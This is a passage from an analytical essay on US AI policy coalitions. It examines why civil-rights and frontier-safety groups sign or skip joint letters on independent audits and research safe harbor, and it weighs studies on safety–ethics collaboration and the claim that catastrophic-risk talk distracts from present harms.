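In the letters of July 16, July 31 and September 16, the signers also asked Congress not to override state AI laws, a request unrelated to access. Civil-rights groups want to keep state protections against discrimination, while frontier-safety groups want to keep laws like California's SB 53. This gives them a practical reason to cooperate, which would disappear if Congress protected one kind of state law but not the other.

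### Why a missing signature proves little

The Center for Democracy & Technology signed the civil-rights letter in July, and Gold names it as one of the two leaders of the September 9 letter. It did not sign the letter to the Senate a week later. The procedural explanation predicts this, since only the Senate letter named catastrophic risks. But the center may have disliked something else in the letter, heard about it too late, or never been invited to sign.

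METR didn't sign the Senate letter either, although its staff had just investigated the Hugging Face break-in. That doesn't show that METR opposes independent evaluation, since an organization that needs companies' cooperation may prefer not to lobby against them. US tax law also limits how much lobbying charities can do, which is one reason several signers have a separate "action" arm.

A letter's audience also affects who signs it. A frontier-safety group that hopes to win Republican votes might avoid a letter to a Democratic commission even if it supports every request. Organizations seldom explain why they didn't sign something, so signatory lists are better evidence of who works together than of who disagrees.

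### How much the vague wording matters

The coalitions that signed the July 16 and September 16 letters both asked for mandatory independent audits, but an audit that satisfied one coalition might not address the other's concerns at all. Three organizations signed both letters, which is consistent because an organization can want both kinds of audit.

When six companies promised the White House that they would hire an external auditor, nobody had defined what the auditor could access or what standard it would apply. Their promise is the best evidence that vague terms make agreement easier.

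Vagueness might also explain some of the support for the 2024 letter. Longpre called it "really an easy lift" and offered to explain why in private. The accompanying paper had draft legal promises and an appeals procedure, but the signers endorsed a short letter asking for basic protections and fairer access. Even so, the letter was more specific than a call for "audits", because it asked companies not to sue or suspend people for good-faith research, and a company would know whether it had kept that promise.

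### People who work across the camps

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers work together. They collected 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and sorted them by keywords. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same category. They also traced chains of co-authors between the fields and found that only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were within five links of each other, compared with the 21.5% expected if the labels were random.

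The most connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest chains between the fields. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random, the same 1% still lay on 52.9% of the chains. They conclude that cooperation depends on a few people, which may be true, but a few prolific authors connect almost any two groups of AI researchers.

About half of the authors had used terms from both fields, so the fields overlap more in subject than in collaboration. However, a single keyword was enough to put an author in the mixed category, and the study covered academic co-authors, not advocates who sign letters.

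These results are evidence against the camps being largely the same people, but a few people can still spread a proposal widely. Longpre and colleagues adapted their safe harbor from the Knight First Amendment Institute's proposal for social media research. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues took part of their argument for the safe harbor from a report on bug bounties by the Algorithmic Justice League, which Joy Buolamwini founded. The league had borrowed the bounty from security research. Among the advocacy groups, ARI and Public Citizen play a similar role. Public Citizen's *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), the July 31 letter, links to the civil-rights letter.

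The proposals look alike partly because some of the same people were involved in them, but this overlap explains less about why so many others, who rarely work together, were willing to support them.

### The fear that catastrophe crowds out discrimination

Some fairness researchers think the focus on catastrophic risk harms their cause, because talent, money and attention go to unlikely future disasters while people whom AI systems already harm wait for justice. Roytburg and Miller call this the "distraction argument". They cite, among other sources, a *Wired* essay by Timnit Gebru, who wrote *Gender Shades* with Buolamwini. The essay's title calls effective altruism's version of AI safety "dangerous".

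Roytburg and Miller also describe engineers' complaint that demands for "justice" or "inclusivity" are too imprecise to build into a system. This is a weak objection to fairness audits, because New York's auditors have an exact formula for comparing selection rates. There is no such agreement on how much help with a virus is too much for an AI system to give.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of the distraction argument in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, according to the Zurich research initiative DIZH. Participants who read dramatic warnings about AI remained very concerned about its present problems. In a University of Zurich announcement, Hoes said discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

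The essay *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* cites this result and advises readers to assume that claims of distraction are generally false. That goes too far. A member of the public can worry about two things at once, but the experiments didn't test whether those concerns compete for a foundation's fixed budget or a Senate committee's limited time.

Neither the July FRONTIER Act nor the White House accord requires audits for discrimination, which gives fairness researchers some reason to worry that attention to catastrophic risk has crowded out attention to discrimination. But the omissions don't show that this happened, because Congress might not have required bias audits anyway.

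ARI, Public Citizen and Demand Progress Action had asked House Democrats for bias audits two months before the Senate letter, and they could have asked for both kinds of audit in that letter. They might have lost some signers, but senators would have found it harder to satisfy the coalition with a law that did not require audits of hiring tools.
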